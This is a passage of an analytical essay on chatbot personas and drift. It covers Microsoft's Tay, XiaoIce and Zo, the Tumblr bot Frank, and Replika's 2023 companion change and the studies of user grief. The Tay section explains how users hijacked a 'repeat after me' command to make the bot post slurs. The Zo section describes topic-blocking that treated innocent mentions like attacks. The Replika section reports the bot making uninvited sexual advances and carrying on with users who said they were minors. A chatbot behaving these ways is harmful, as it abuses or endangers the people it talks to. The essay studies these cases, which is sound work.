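Thomas at first wrote that text entered through the command became part of Tay's language and turned up in later replies. He then searched for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim the same day. Know Your Meme says that Tay began raising the forum's favourite themes with people who had not mentioned them, but it gives no example.

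The unprompted posts are the best evidence that Tay learned from users, but they have other possible explanations. Tay's original training data, which Microsoft described only as public, anonymised and filtered, may already have contained the offensive material. Or Tay may have combined harmless pieces of text badly. Thomas suggests that, if asked about Christianity, Tay could have used the same sentence pattern to say that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, and nobody would have noticed.

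Within 15 hours, Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also wrote "i love feminism now". These contradictions also don't settle whether it was learning during that time. Neff and Nagy say that Tay, like XiaoIce, stored common conversations and ranked possible answers from them. A bot that chooses among sentences written by many people can contradict itself without learning anything new.

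The origin of the "repeat after me" command is also uncertain. BuzzFeed News calls it a game. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas infers that Microsoft took it from ALICE, an old open-source chatbot whose rules include "repeat after me" and "repeat this". The similarity is weak evidence, because any programmer might write such a rule, and the version of ALICE that Thomas tried answered "repeat after me" with three dots.

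Most of the worst posts very probably came from the copying command. Learning from hostile users may have added to them, but no published example clearly shows this. Microsoft never released Tay's architecture or its logs, which could settle the question.

### What one day can show about drift

Most of Tay's abusive tweets therefore resulted from users manipulating it, and there is little evidence that its persona drifted on its own. Its goodnight message used the same chirpy slang as its first tweet, though a staff member may have written the goodnight message.

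Comparing Tay's average morning and evening tweets would almost certainly give a high drift score, but the score would also reflect a change in who was writing to Tay. A bot that answers questions about Hitler will write about Hitler whether or not its persona has changed. A fairer test would ask Tay the same harmless questions at 9 am and 11 pm. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and its results would still be hard to interpret because Microsoft was altering the bot's learning during the day, according to Know Your Meme.

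A day is also too short to show whether a change lasts. Thomas quotes a developer whose own chatbot became racist a day or two after he switched it on, mainly because of one vitriolic user. He left it running, and some months later it had picked up more words from other people and was much less racist, with occasional lapses. This is only a comment on a web forum, but it suggests that a bot that really learns from its users can be corrupted quickly and then slowly recover, which Tay had no time to do.

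### Microsoft's explanation and its critics

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised on 25 March in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, and admitted to a "critical oversight" about this attack. TNW's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016) reported that Microsoft had built filters and stress-tested the bot on a small group of users, and noted that Lee did not identify the vulnerability. The vulnerability was probably the command.

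Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, doubted that there was much coordination, since people don't need a plan to send silly messages to a chatbot. He is probably right about the afternoon. In the evening people were loosely coordinated, following shared instructions, but a company releasing a bot on Twitter should expect that much.

Other critics thought Microsoft was at fault whatever the users had done. Quinn wrote that designers had failed if they weren't asking how someone could use their product to hurt people. The designer Caroline Sinders said it was a design flaw that people could teach a bot to be racist. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, recalled a warning from the year before, when the media company Gawker got a Coca-Cola bot to post passages from *Mein Kampf*. Thomas blamed poor quality control, saying that routine checks should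 have found the command and removed it before the release.

Ingram also cites the technology analyst Azeem Azhar, who suggested a list of forbidden words, a narrower range of replies, or human moderators for the first few days. The word list would have stopped many of the posts, including the one about Gervais, which named Hitler. It would have missed "It was made up", which is offensive only as an answer to a question about the Holocaust. Human moderators would have caught both. At 100 tweets a minute, with five seconds to check each one, Microsoft would have needed about nine moderators at a time, which it could easily have afforded.

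These critics have the stronger argument. The users who dictated the slurs were responsible for them, but only Microsoft could have removed the command. Bryson (2016) makes roughly this judgement in *Bot authoring is not tool building*. She thought Microsoft should have known better, because other developers already met a higher standard, but gave it credit for taking responsibility for the mistake.

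### Why XiaoIce's success did not carry over

In his apology, Lee said some 40 million people in China were using XiaoIce and enjoying it. Neff and Nagy go further and treat Tay and XiaoIce as functionally similar code used by different publics. XiaoIce had also had trouble over foul language, but on a much smaller scale than Tay.

Censorship is a popular explanation for why XiaoIce didn't turn abusive as Tay did, and it probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes the journalist Peter Bright, who suggested that Chinese censors protected XiaoIce by deleting forbidden messages and by making users afraid of losing their accounts. But BuzzFeed News reports that Microsoft's similar bot in Japan had no such trouble either, even though Japan has no comparable system of censorship.

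Tay's public replies made it a more attractive target than a bot in a private chat. Someone who coaxed a vile remark out of Tay on Twitter got a post from a Microsoft account that everyone could see, rather than just a screenshot, and could aim it at a real person such as Quinn. Neff and Nagy describe the Chinese networks as less public, but XiaoIce also talked to millions of people on Weibo, where posts can be public, so this difference is one of degree.

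XiaoIce also had a polite persona and filtered replies, which left little room for abuse. Tay played a teenager with no restraint, so rude remarks were in character and it was harder to tell from tone alone when something had gone wrong.

Organised hostility was probably the most important difference between XiaoIce's situation and Tay's. XiaoIce's record showed how a bot fared with people who mostly wanted company or amusement, but Tay's safety on Twitter depended on the few who wanted to break it. Trials with ordinary users reveal little about such people. If one person in 10,000 would seriously try to break a bot, a trial with 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of including none of them, while a public of 100,000 would include about ten. One was enough on Twitter, because after the first user found the command, anyone who could read 4chan could use it five minutes later.

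### Zo, the successor

Microsoft released Zo in December 2016, first on Kik, where its conversations were private. IEEE Spectrum describes it as a "politically correct" version of Tay. Microsoft designed it to shut down talk of politics, religion and other contentious subjects. If a user kept pressing, Zo left with a line such as "im better than u bye", which kept some of Tay's teenage manner but gave the user nothing worth posting on a forum.

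A bot that blocks religion as a subject treats a teenager who mentions her mosque in passing much like someone trying to get it to say a slur. The rule also failed at least once, when Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was violent.

Even so, Zo ran until 2019 without a collapse like Tay's. Microsoft had both moved the bot into private chats and restricted the subjects it would discuss, so it is unclear which change protected Zo.

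## Frank and other hobbyist bots on Tumblr and Twitter

Hobbyists also ran bots in the same years, usually alone and without pay. One of the best documented is nostalgebraist-autoresponder, which users called Frank and which posted on the blogging site Tumblr from 2019 to 2023. Its maker is a blogger known as nostalgebraist, and Frank began as an imitation of him. In 2025 a reader asked him whether a base model trained on one real person's writing would behave more consistently than an assistant with an invented personality. He replied that Frank was not a very clean test of this, and in explaining why, he gave a good account of how the bot worked. He had nothing to sell and was open about the bot's faults, but he was recalling a project that had ended two years earlier.

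### From one man's blog to a Tumblr bot

The first versions used GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in several sizes in 2019. nostalgebraist started with the second largest and moved to the largest when it came out. He fine-tuned the model on his own blog and then prompted it to write as the blog's author. The output had some of his style and included names and ideas he had often written about in the mid-2010s, but the statements about them were usually nonsense.

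Conversation was particularly difficult because people on Tumblr reblog one another's posts and add comments, so a bot has to follow several speakers in one thread. In July 2020 nostalgebraist searched GPT-2's training text for discussions, hoping to find a more natural way to lay out Tumblr threads for Frank than the special characters he was using. He found plenty of discussion pages, but the program that extracted their text had typically kept one post and dropped the rest. The training text therefore contained far fewer whole conversations than its sources did, and Frank probably had to learn the form of a conversation mainly from fine-tuning.

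Frank's creator replaced the underlying model whenever a better one appeared. *nostalgebraist-autoresponder-2_7b*, which he put online in May 2021, used GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned). In its final months, Frank ran on the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 1, nearly nine times the size of the largest GPT-2, and made far more sense than before.

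Meanwhile the bot had become popular, and nostalgebraist now wanted it to entertain Tumblr users in general, not just amuse him and his friends by simulating him. He decided that this needed more training data and added more and more of other people's blogs, until his own was "a pinch of salt in an ocean". Frank's posts drifted towards a generic Tumblr style, even when the prompt named nostalgebraist as the author.

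Fine-tuning nudges a model slightly towards each piece of text it reads. If one post in a thousand is nostalgebraist's, the other 999 pull the model towards how Tumblr users write in general. A strong model can learn that a particular username goes with a particular voice and keep that voice separate from the rest, but nostalgebraist suspects that the models he used for most of Frank's life were too weak to do this well. He also followed the common view at the time that more data was always better, whatever its source, and apart from removing some duplicates he "threw it all in there".

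To fix this in the last few versions, he went back to finishing training with an extra pass over his blog alone. The model still learned about Tumblr from everyone, but it learned his writing style last. He thought this made Frank sound much more like him, and although that is only his impression, few people could judge it better.

The loss of Frank's voice is better described as a side effect of an operator's change than as drift. Nobody ordered it, and it happened gradually over several versions, but it followed directly from the operator's decision to change the training data, and the bot's users had no part in it. A comparison of Frank's early and late posts would certainly show a large difference, but it could not show how much of that difference came from the new models, the new data or the new aim.

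### Choosing one post from ten

For each post, Frank's model produced about ten candidates, and several classifiers scored them to help choose one. The most important classifier predicted whether a post would get a lot of likes and reblogs compared with the average for posts made around the same time. Frank's audience was growing, so 60 likes might be a good result when the monthly average was 20 but a poor one when it was 200. A classifier trained on raw counts would mostly learn to recognise recent posts.

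The classifiers were small additions to the language model, not separate programs. Each layer of the model turns the text into a new set of numbers, which the classifiers took as input. This saved memory, since the large model was already loaded. An early version, which nostalgebraist described in *on learning to summarize* in 2020, used two of the layers and left the language model's weights frozen. He found that layers near the middle worked much better than late ones. He guessed that the late layers serve mainly to predict the next word and may have overwritten information about the post as a whole.

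Suppose someone asks Frank whether she likes birds. Of ten candidate replies, seven are a pleasant yes, two are nonsense, and in one she says that a court has forbidden her to own any more birds. If the classifier has learned what Tumblr users reblog, Frank posts the reply about the court.

XiaoIce also ranked candidate replies, but its developers wanted to prolong private conversations, while Frank's classifier was used to pick individual posts that many people would enjoy. According to nostalgebraist, selecting for engagement did not make Frank sycophantic and if anything did the opposite. This may be because most of the people who could like or reblog Frank's answers were bystanders, who would rather read a joke than flattery meant for someone else.

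He also says that selection made Frank very funny, often if not always. He picked his examples himself, so they show how good her best posts were rather than her typical ones. Still, he has a fair point against people who say language models can't be funny, since they usually judge by assistants, which play a character whose jokes are bad.

### How far selection can change a persona

Selection alone can change a bot's apparent character a great deal. Take some trait, such as a joke at Frank's own expense, and suppose that it turns up in 10% of candidates, that the candidates are independent of one another, and that the classifier always ranks a candidate with the trait above one without it. Frank then posts something without the trait only when all ten candidates lack it. Each one lacks it with probability 0.9, so all ten do with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The trait therefore appears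 in about 65% of posts. In general, if a share p of the candidates have the trait and the system chooses from n of them, the share of posts with the trait is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the classifier always avoids the trait, it gets through only when every candidate has it, which happens with probability pⁿ. For ten candidates the results are:

| Candidates with the trait | Posts with it, if always preferred | Posts with it, if always avoided |
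|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | practically none |
| 10% | 65.1% | practically none |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | practically all | 34.9% |

Someone who read only the posts would think that self-mockery was central to Frank's character, although the model produced it only one time in ten. The classifier can create this impression without any change to the model's weights. If the operator switched it off, self-mocking jokes would immediately fall back to 10% of posts, and followers would probably think he had replaced the model.

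Real selection is weaker than this, because no classifier selects for a trait every time. If a candidate with the trait is only three times as likely to be chosen as one without it, the trait appears in about 22% of posts. Candidates are also not fully independent, since they all answer the same message. Suppose half the messages Frank receives never lead to self-mockery and the other half lead to it in 20% of candidates. Self-mockery still appears in 10% of candidates overall, but even a classifier that always selects it when it is available can raise its share of posts to only about 45%.

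Choosing from ten also cannot make any kind of post more than ten times as common as it was among the candidates, so a phrase that the model writes once in a million tries will appear at most once in 100,000 posts. Training has no such limit. In *on learning to summarize*, nostalgebraist discusses an experiment in which OpenAI trained a model to write summaries that would score highly with a second model, which had learned to predict human preferences. When the model was trained too hard for the score, its summaries came to end with one particular rude phrase that the second model happened to rate highly. Frank's classifier must have had similar flaws, but choosing from ten limited their effect. Nor could it make GPT-2 coherent, since Frank still posted nonsense when all ten candidates were nonsense.

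Frank also had a mood, which likewise worked through selection. The tone of the messages people sent her raised or lowered a running score, which affected whether the system favoured cheerful or gloomy candidates. Users could therefore make her more cheerful or gloomier, but their influence over the persona was much narrower than that of Tay's users, because even a hostile crowd could not use the mood score to dictate what Frank said.

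### A name without a steady character

nostalgebraist's own verdict is that Frank had no consistent character, apart from being an entertaining "shitposter", someone who posts deliberately absurd jokes. From one post to the next she was wildly inconsistent about her own traits.

The way the system chose posts probably contributed to this. The engagement classifier scored each post separately, and nostalgebraist describes no step that compared new posts with old ones. If Frank said on Monday that she had three brothers and on Tuesday that geese had raised her, both could be good jokes, and the contradiction wouldn't lower either post's score. Inconsistency might even help, since a base model can invent stranger claims when they don't have to match earlier ones. Later bots that keep and edit their own memory, such as Void and Penny on Bluesky, can at least look up what they have said.

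His verdict is right about facts but perhaps a little harsh about persona. Habits are part of a persona too, and Frank's habit of being funny in a Tumblr way lasted even as he replaced the model several times and rebuilt the training data. Selection for engagement plausibly explains this, because it kept favouring the same sort of post whichever model wrote the candidates. But this made Frank recognisable mostly as a type. With the names removed, a reader could probably have told one of her posts from an assistant's answer, but might have struggled to tell it from another Tumblr joker's.

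Frank's name and gender were her most stable traits. Early on, people asked the bot for its name and gender, and its answers led nostalgebraist and other users to call it "she" and Frank, short for Francis Owen. These answers came about by chance, and the same model could easily have generated a different name. Users then reinforced the name by writing messages such as "Hi Frank", which put it into the text the model read before answering and would have made the model more likely to answer as Frank.

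Calling the bot Frank is weak evidence that users were attached to her. People also name boats and cars, and a name is useful when thousands of people want to talk about the same bot. The name shows that users treated Frank as one individual, but not whether any of them went to her for comfort or missed her badly afterwards.

nostalgebraist was asked whether imitating a real person makes a model more consistent, but Frank's history doesn't show whether it does. The early versions imitated one person but were too weak to do it well. The later ones were stronger, but they were trained on many people's writing, and a classifier that favored jokes chose their posts. A fair test would train a strong base model on one person's writing and post a random candidate instead of the most engaging one. nostalgebraist has sometimes thought of reviving Frank with the old data and a much better model, but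 has never felt excited enough to do it.

### Did it matter that a machine was writing?

Frank's followers knew they were reading a program, but followers of the Twitter account @Horse_ebooks spent two years reading posts by a person they took for a program. The account began as spam, advertising e-books with fragments of text that a program had cut from them, often in mid-sentence. The fragments were accidentally funny or poetic, and the account became famous. In September 2013 *The New Yorker* revealed that Jacob Bakkila, an artist who worked at BuzzFeed, had taken over the account in 2011 and had been writing its posts himself as a performance. By then it had about 200,000 followers.

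Some admirers felt cheated, although the posts themselves had not changed. They had enjoyed the idea that a mindless program had stumbled on a line like "Everything happens so much", which is less surprising from an artist who meant it to sound that way. Comparing early and late posts could not reveal this loss, because it came from a change in what followers believed about who was writing. The 2011 handover also shows the risk of judging continuity by voice, since a person replaced the program and most followers carried on as before.

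The idea of a program that writes accidental poetry persisted after the revelation. In August 2018 the programmer Leonard Richardson released a set of text tools for bot makers that included "the *_ebooks algorithm", according to his blog, Crummy (2018).

The maker of @gptupaguy, meorge, understood the appeal of machine authorship. The Twitter bot, launched in December 2020, used GPT-2 to write one-line descriptions of imaginary people, such as "guy who just realized he's not a girl". Within six months it had more than 8,700 followers. Another of meorge's bots joined two random nouns into titles for imaginary video games. In *The future of @gptupaguy, and my plans for summer 2021*, meorge (2021) offered to take followers' suggestions for the game titles but not for the "guys", because being a bot was a much more important part of @gptupaguy's identity.

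By then, @gptupaguy's maker could no longer produce new posts with the "magic" of the early ones. Each new attempt at fine-tuning produced either dull posts, from too little training, or lines copied word for word from the training data, from too much. The early models had fallen between the two, having learned the form of the joke without yet memorising the jokes. nostalgebraist had a related problem with Frank. When he trained a model on the same text more than once, its errors on text it had not seen jumped after the first pass and never came down again. This convinced him that repeated text was harmful, so he removed duplicates from Frank's training data.

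The maker of @gptupaguy could presumably have gone back to an old model if a copy survived, but that would not have supplied new material to train the next one. Changes in the model may also not fully explain why the posts lost their appeal. A joke with a fixed form gets less funny with repetition, and a maker who has read thousands of examples will tire of it sooner than a follower who sees a few a day. Without a blind comparison of early and late posts, it is hard to tell how much the posts had worsened and how much the maker had simply tired of them.

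### Endings that makers chose

@gptupaguy wound down so gradually that its maker never saw anyone mention it. The bot slowed from a post every half hour to one every hour, with a queue of more than 2,000 finished posts due to last until late August 2021. The queue would have lasted about six weeks at the old rate. A bot that posts from a queue has a perfectly stable persona, because new events can't affect what it posts next. But it also no longer responds to anyone, and @gptupaguy's followers couldn't tell that from the posts alone.

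Richardson's first real social media bot, Frances Daily, had a planned ending. It finished in 2018, six and a half years after its launch, having been silent for two of those years. By the time Richardson grew disgusted with Twitter, the bot had only twelve posts left, so he didn't move it to Mastodon as he had his other bots. He wrote on Crummy that seeing it completed meant a great deal to him.

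In 2023, nostalgebraist shut Frank down because he was tired of running her, even though she was using the best model she had ever had. He later said that the project had been exhausting by the end and that it felt nice to be done with it. A hobbyist's bot usually depends on one person's patience, while a company can reassign a tired engineer's work. Frank's success added to the strain, because a bot for thousands of strangers needed more data and upkeep than one for a few friends.

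### Endings that platforms imposed

Most Twitter bots depended on the company's API, the set of commands through which programs read and post. A change to the API could stop a bot overnight, whatever its maker wanted. @LinkArchiver stopped working in August 2018, when Twitter turned off the live feed it relied on. The bot, a tool with no persona, saved copies of the web pages that its users linked to. In just over a year, it had archived about 7.2 million links from some 9,000 users. Higgins noted in *Shutting down @LinkArchiver, the Twitter link backup bot* that the last link it archived was to a newspaper story about an internet provider slowing down firefighters' connections in California.

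Higgins decided not to repair the bot after Twitter broke it, though he thought a redesigned version could probably have survived by asking Twitter for new tweets at regular intervals. He invited anyone who wanted to write that version to do so, but was not eager to do it himself, "given the way Twitter is".

The end of free access to Twitter's API in February 2023 had a similar effect. Liberate Science's *Shutting down our preprint bots* (2023) announced the end of three bots that had posted new research papers, the oldest bot since 2017. The reasons included the new charge, people leaving Twitter, and the replacements that volunteers had already built on Mastodon. A modest fee or a week of rewriting may be enough to make an unpaid maker shut down a bot that was already barely worth the trouble.

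Bots that post links are easy to replace, because followers want the links and don't care who posts them. A bot with a character is harder to move to another site, because even if its maker runs the same code there, most of the followers stay behind, along with the old threads and running jokes.

Many bot makers moved to Mastodon, where the server botsin.space welcomed bots. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the server's monthly active accounts rose from 700 to 1,100 and its monthly posts from just under a million to three million, according to Muffinlabs' *botsin.space postmortem* (2024). That raised the average from about 1,400 posts a month per active account to about 2,700. One person ran the server. Its running costs took years to pass $50 a month but later passed $100. Keeping it online also took expert work. A failed software upgrade in 2022 took the server down for several days,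 and its operator nearly gave up then.

On 16 December 2024 the operator stopped all new posts. The operator chose this ending, but everyone else with a bot on the server had to accept it. It was much kinder than Twitter's. The operator announced it beforehand, let bot makers log in, download their archives and move their accounts, and planned to keep the old posts online for as long as possible. Hundreds of people responded, nearly all with thanks and only one or two with anger. But they were thanking the operator for years of unpaid work, so their messages are little evidence of how attached anyone was to the bots.

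Several people and organisations offered money or offered to take over the server. Muffinlabs gives several reasons for refusing. The operator no longer wanted to run the server and feared that new owners would change its rules, such as its block on Meta's network, Threads. A handover would also have given them private data, including the identities of makers who had stayed anonymous. At least one offer came from a known bad actor using a throwaway account, who would have gained control of bots that people already followed and trusted. Closing the server ended the bots' run there and prevented anyone else from posting through them.

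## Replika: grief after a company changed its companions

Frank's followers all lost the same bot when she shut down, but Replika, an app from the San Francisco company Luka, gives each user their own companion. In February 2023 Luka changed how these companions behaved without warning users, and many of them wrote as if a partner had rejected them or died.

### One product, many characters

Luka launched Replika in 2017. In March 2023, Tong reported for Reuters in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* that Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said she had originally intended the app to bring back to life a friend she had lost. By then the app had 2 million users, 250,000 of them paying, and users were inventing their own characters.

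One user, Travis Butterworth, was a leatherworker in Denver who had temporarily closed his business during the pandemic and was lonely. He designed a female companion with pink hair and a face tattoo, and the chatbot called itself Lily Rose. They began as friends, then moved on to romance and later to erotic roleplay, acting out sexual scenes in text. Eventually they "married" in the app.

Replika users chose part of their companion's persona themselves. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), subscribers could make their companion a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and users could buy changes to its appearance, personality and knowledge. A subscription cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Roughly half of all users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

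The rest of the persona came from conversation. Luka described the process to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, which summarised it in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka stored details about each user, such as interests and topics of conversation, and the model based its replies on the latest messages. But all the companions shared one system. Luka fine-tuned the model on users' ratings of replies, such as "love" or "meaningless", and on snippets of the rated conversations, with names removed. Shared filters screened for harmful phrases and could make the model change the subject.

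Two companions could therefore seem like different people. Bud has green hair and tattooed arms, and his user, Sarah Trainor, credits him with helping her through the pandemic, personal losses and other hard times. *Are Chatbots Better Partners?* (Ellerton, 2026) takes her account from Replika's own website, so it is also advertising. Lily Rose and Bud share no history, but one change to the model or the filters could alter every such character on the same day.

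### February 2023

On 2 February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The order, Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), was mainly about children. Journalists had tested the app and received replies unsuitable for minors. Anyone could open an account with a name, an email address and a gender, and the app didn't block users even when they said they were under age. The Garante was also worried about emotionally fragile adults, because Luka advertised Replika as a way to improve one's mood, and a product that affects mood can do more harm to people who are already vulnerable.

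User reviews of Replika support this concern. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) reports that reviewers complained of uninvited sexual advances and that the bot often continued after users said they were minors. One reviewer wrote that the bot began by offering nude pictures of itself in return for a $110 subscription.

Luka blocked the app in Italy and also removed erotic roleplay for adults in every country, which the order did not require. Kuyda told Reuters that the removal had nothing to do with the Italian order or with investors, and that she wanted to set safety standards and allow nothing beyond "PG-13 romance". Yet Luka's 31 March letter to the Garante listed its restrictions on sexual conversation among the steps it had taken in connection with the order. Kuyda may already have been planning the change, but the order very likely affected its timing.

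Most users seem to have learned of the change when they began a sexual scene and their companion said "let's change the subject" or suggested doing something they were both comfortable with. Butterworth had no notice from Luka that it had altered its product, so he experienced the change as his wife in the app turning him down.

He sometimes saw glimpses of the old Lily Rose before she turned cold again, and suspected further code updates. De Freitas and colleagues also think Luka may have adjusted its filters several times. This made it hard to know whether anything had ended. *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps* (De Freitas and Cohen, 2025) names "ambiguous loss" as one of those risks. Psychologists use the term when someone is gone in one sense and still present in another.

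On Reddit, one user reported crying after a last loving conversation, and another compared the change to a partner having a lobotomy, according to *AI Gossip* (2025). Forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Butterworth said the isolation was the worst part, because he couldn't tell the people around him what he was grieving for. He found some comfort with a woman in California who had also lost her companion, and the two began to role-play by text.

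On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let everyone who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version, including erotic roleplay. Kuyda said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". People who joined later did not get erotic roleplay.

### How close users felt to their companions

De Freitas and colleagues began with two surveys. For the first, they recruited 101 people from Replika forums on Reddit and asked them to rate their relationships with eight things: a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close relative, a brand, an app and their Replika. Participants rated how much they could count on each one and how satisfied they were with it. They showed how close they felt to each by choosing from seven pictures of two circles with increasing overlap. Replika scored higher than everything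 except the close relative on all three questions.

The paper's abstract says that users felt closer to Replika than to their best human friend, but the survey asked only about "your close friend", which is a slightly weaker comparison. The participants also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands. The researchers suggest that the participants may be more reclusive than most people, in which case their ratings may reflect weak friendships as well as a strong bond with Replika. De Freitas reports that in similar research, ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship.

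For the second survey, the researchers recruited 120 participants through the app's official forum and chat channel, with help from Replika's chief executive. Participants imagined various things ceasing to exist, including their Replika, a pet, a car and a favourite app, and rated their disappointment and mourning out of 100. The researchers asked about disappointment first so that people would not use the mourning questions to express mere annoyance.

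Participants expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app (75.4) as by losing Replika (74.9), but they expected to mourn Replika (64.0) more than any other product, including a favourite brand (46.6), though less than a pet (74.8). People who follow Replika's official channels are probably fonder of it than most users, and people often misjudge how they will feel. But if participants had been exaggerating all their feelings about Replika, they should also have expected to be more disappointed by losing it than by losing other products.

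### Reddit before and after

To study a real loss, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023 and split them at 3 February. One program classed each post as positive, negative or neutral, and another identified its main emotion. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before that date to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60.

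The researchers checked whether this could be a seasonal pattern. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 but fell by 1 point around the same date in 2022, a difference of 12 points. Another Replika update, in June 2023, brought no such rise, so users do not object to every update. However, the Garante announced its order on 3 February, the same day that separates the earlier posts from the later ones, so some of the later anger may have been about the ban itself.

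Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts that the program had classed as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the Replika and 40 described the total loss of the companion. The program was therefore a rough guide to any single post, but most of the sadness it found concerned the change. "Joyful" posts also became more common, mainly because the program missed irony or people were sharing jokes, memories and ways around the filter.

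The number of posts containing phrases about poor mental health, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63. Their share of all posts rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%, but they were still rare.

The team's 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* compares this event with OpenAI's move to GPT-5 in August 2025, which replaced a model that many users had found warmer. The researchers analysed 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT forums from the 30 days before and after each update, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), an article in Harvard's own news outlet.

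| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Mentions of mental health among posts expressing attachment-related loss | about 20% | about 15% |

The rise was 25 points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT. Boles plausibly connects the stronger reaction to Replika's focus on intimate relationships. De Freitas also reports that, in both groups, signs of poor mental health and wishes for the old version were more common among people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. But OpenAI had advertised its update in advance and Luka had not. The ChatGPT forum also presumably includes many people who use it only for work, and their posts would make the forum's reaction look weaker. Two events are too few to tell how much each of these differences mattered.

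The size of the rise in negative Replika posts also differs between the two analyses. The daily averages in the 2024 preprint imply that about 25% of posts were negative before the change, while the later version gives 13%. Both give about 38% afterwards, so the rise is clear in both but about twice as large in the later version. The analyses cover almost the same weeks, so the difference probably comes from how they classified or selected posts.

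The mental health percentages are shares of the posts that expressed this kind of loss, not of all posts or all Replika users. If 1,000 people posted once each and 100 of them expressed this kind of loss, about 20 would have used a term such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". Some of the 20 would have been unwell before the update, and others would have been using the words loosely. De Freitas told Boles that the research captures only markers in language and does not diagnose anyone.

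The event may also have changed who was posting. In the preprint's data, the Replika forums went from 93 posts a day to 374. If the regular posters had carried on as before, with 23 negative posts among their 93, the totals would still match the real ones if 118 of the other 281 daily posts (42%) were negative. No regular poster would need to have become unhappier. Following the same people from January into February would show how much of the rise in negative posts came from newcomers.

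Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for the same pattern in 30 changes and closures on 19 platforms. They compared each companion forum's posts with its earlier trend and with posts from unrelated forums over the same period. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose when these events began, and several kinds of distress rose more when the change cut off more of the relationship. This makes it much less likely that Replika was an isolated case. But except where users lost their companion altogether, the researchers included a change only if users' bad reactions to it were already documented, so the study provides little evidence of how often an ordinary update causes distress.

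### Experiments on identity discontinuity

De Freitas and colleagues think that users grieved because they perceived an identity discontinuity, meaning that the changed companion no longer seemed to be the same individual. They draw on research into how people judge whether someone is still the same person, for example after a brain disease. Changes in morality or personality usually affect these judgements more than memory loss does. Lily Rose kept her name and pink hair, and a check of her stated facts might have found nothing wrong, but she treated Butterworth differently.

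In the first experiment, 320 users of various companion apps imagined that the company had updated their companion. Some read that it was the same as before, and others read that it had become cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original. The table gives their average mourning scores out of 100.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return to the original |
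|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Because people were randomly assigned a story to read, the coldness must have caused the higher scores. The option to return reduced mourning by about 12 points, but it remained well above the level for an unchanged companion. When nothing had changed, the same option slightly increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

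The second experiment tested improvements. Some of its 302 participants imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language. Others imagined that it could now talk to many more people at once and was in love with more than 600 of them.

| Imagined update | No longer the same individual | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.4 | 13.9 |
| Better understanding of language | 45.7 | 21.4 |
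| In love with hundreds of others | 57.2 | 40.0 |

These results only partly support the researchers' explanation. Better language skills made the companion seem 27 points less like the same individual but raised mourning by less than 8 points. Falling in love with hundreds of others made it seem 39 points less like the same individual and raised mourning by 26. So users can accept that a companion has become a somewhat different individual without grieving much, as long as the relationship seems intact. Feeling unloved probably matters at least as much as discontinuity, and jealousy could explain the last row without a theory of identity.

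In the researchers' statistical analysis, perceived discontinuity accounted for much of the effect on mourning. But participants rated discontinuity and mourning on the same page, and the experiments never varied discontinuity while keeping the companion's affection constant. The two ratings may therefore partly reflect a single dislike of the new version. The researchers had also planned to test whether the option to return softened grief after people perceived a different individual. Once they had the data, they concluded instead that the option made people less likely to perceive the companion as a different individual.

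The experiments show only what kind of change people expect to mourn. Reddit users reacted strongly to a real change, though the causes of their reactions are harder to separate. Together, the experiments and posts are good evidence that Luka's change hurt some users, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how many.

### A changed individual, a lost feature or a broken purchase?

Some users clearly missed the erotic roleplay. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that when apps such as Replika tightened their rules on sexual or intense roleplay, unhappy users often recommended other platforms, mostly ones that allowed more erotic content. A different chatbot with looser rules would not satisfy someone mourning one particular character, though some users may have hoped to rebuild their old companion on the new platform.

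Others felt cheated as customers. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, about five times the 63 that used phrases about poor mental health. The comparison is crude, since a search can find the word "refund" more easily than the many ways people describe despair, but it shows that money was a large part of the argument. Kuyda said that Luka had never promised adult content. The company's former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, told Reuters that Luka had put more emphasis on sexual roleplay after seeing that it brought in subscriptions. Kuyda denied luring users with promises of sex, but admitted that the company had briefly advertised "NSFW" pictures. Luka also told the Garante that it kept all adult content behind a paywall, so people who had paid for that content had a fair complaint regardless of the advertising.

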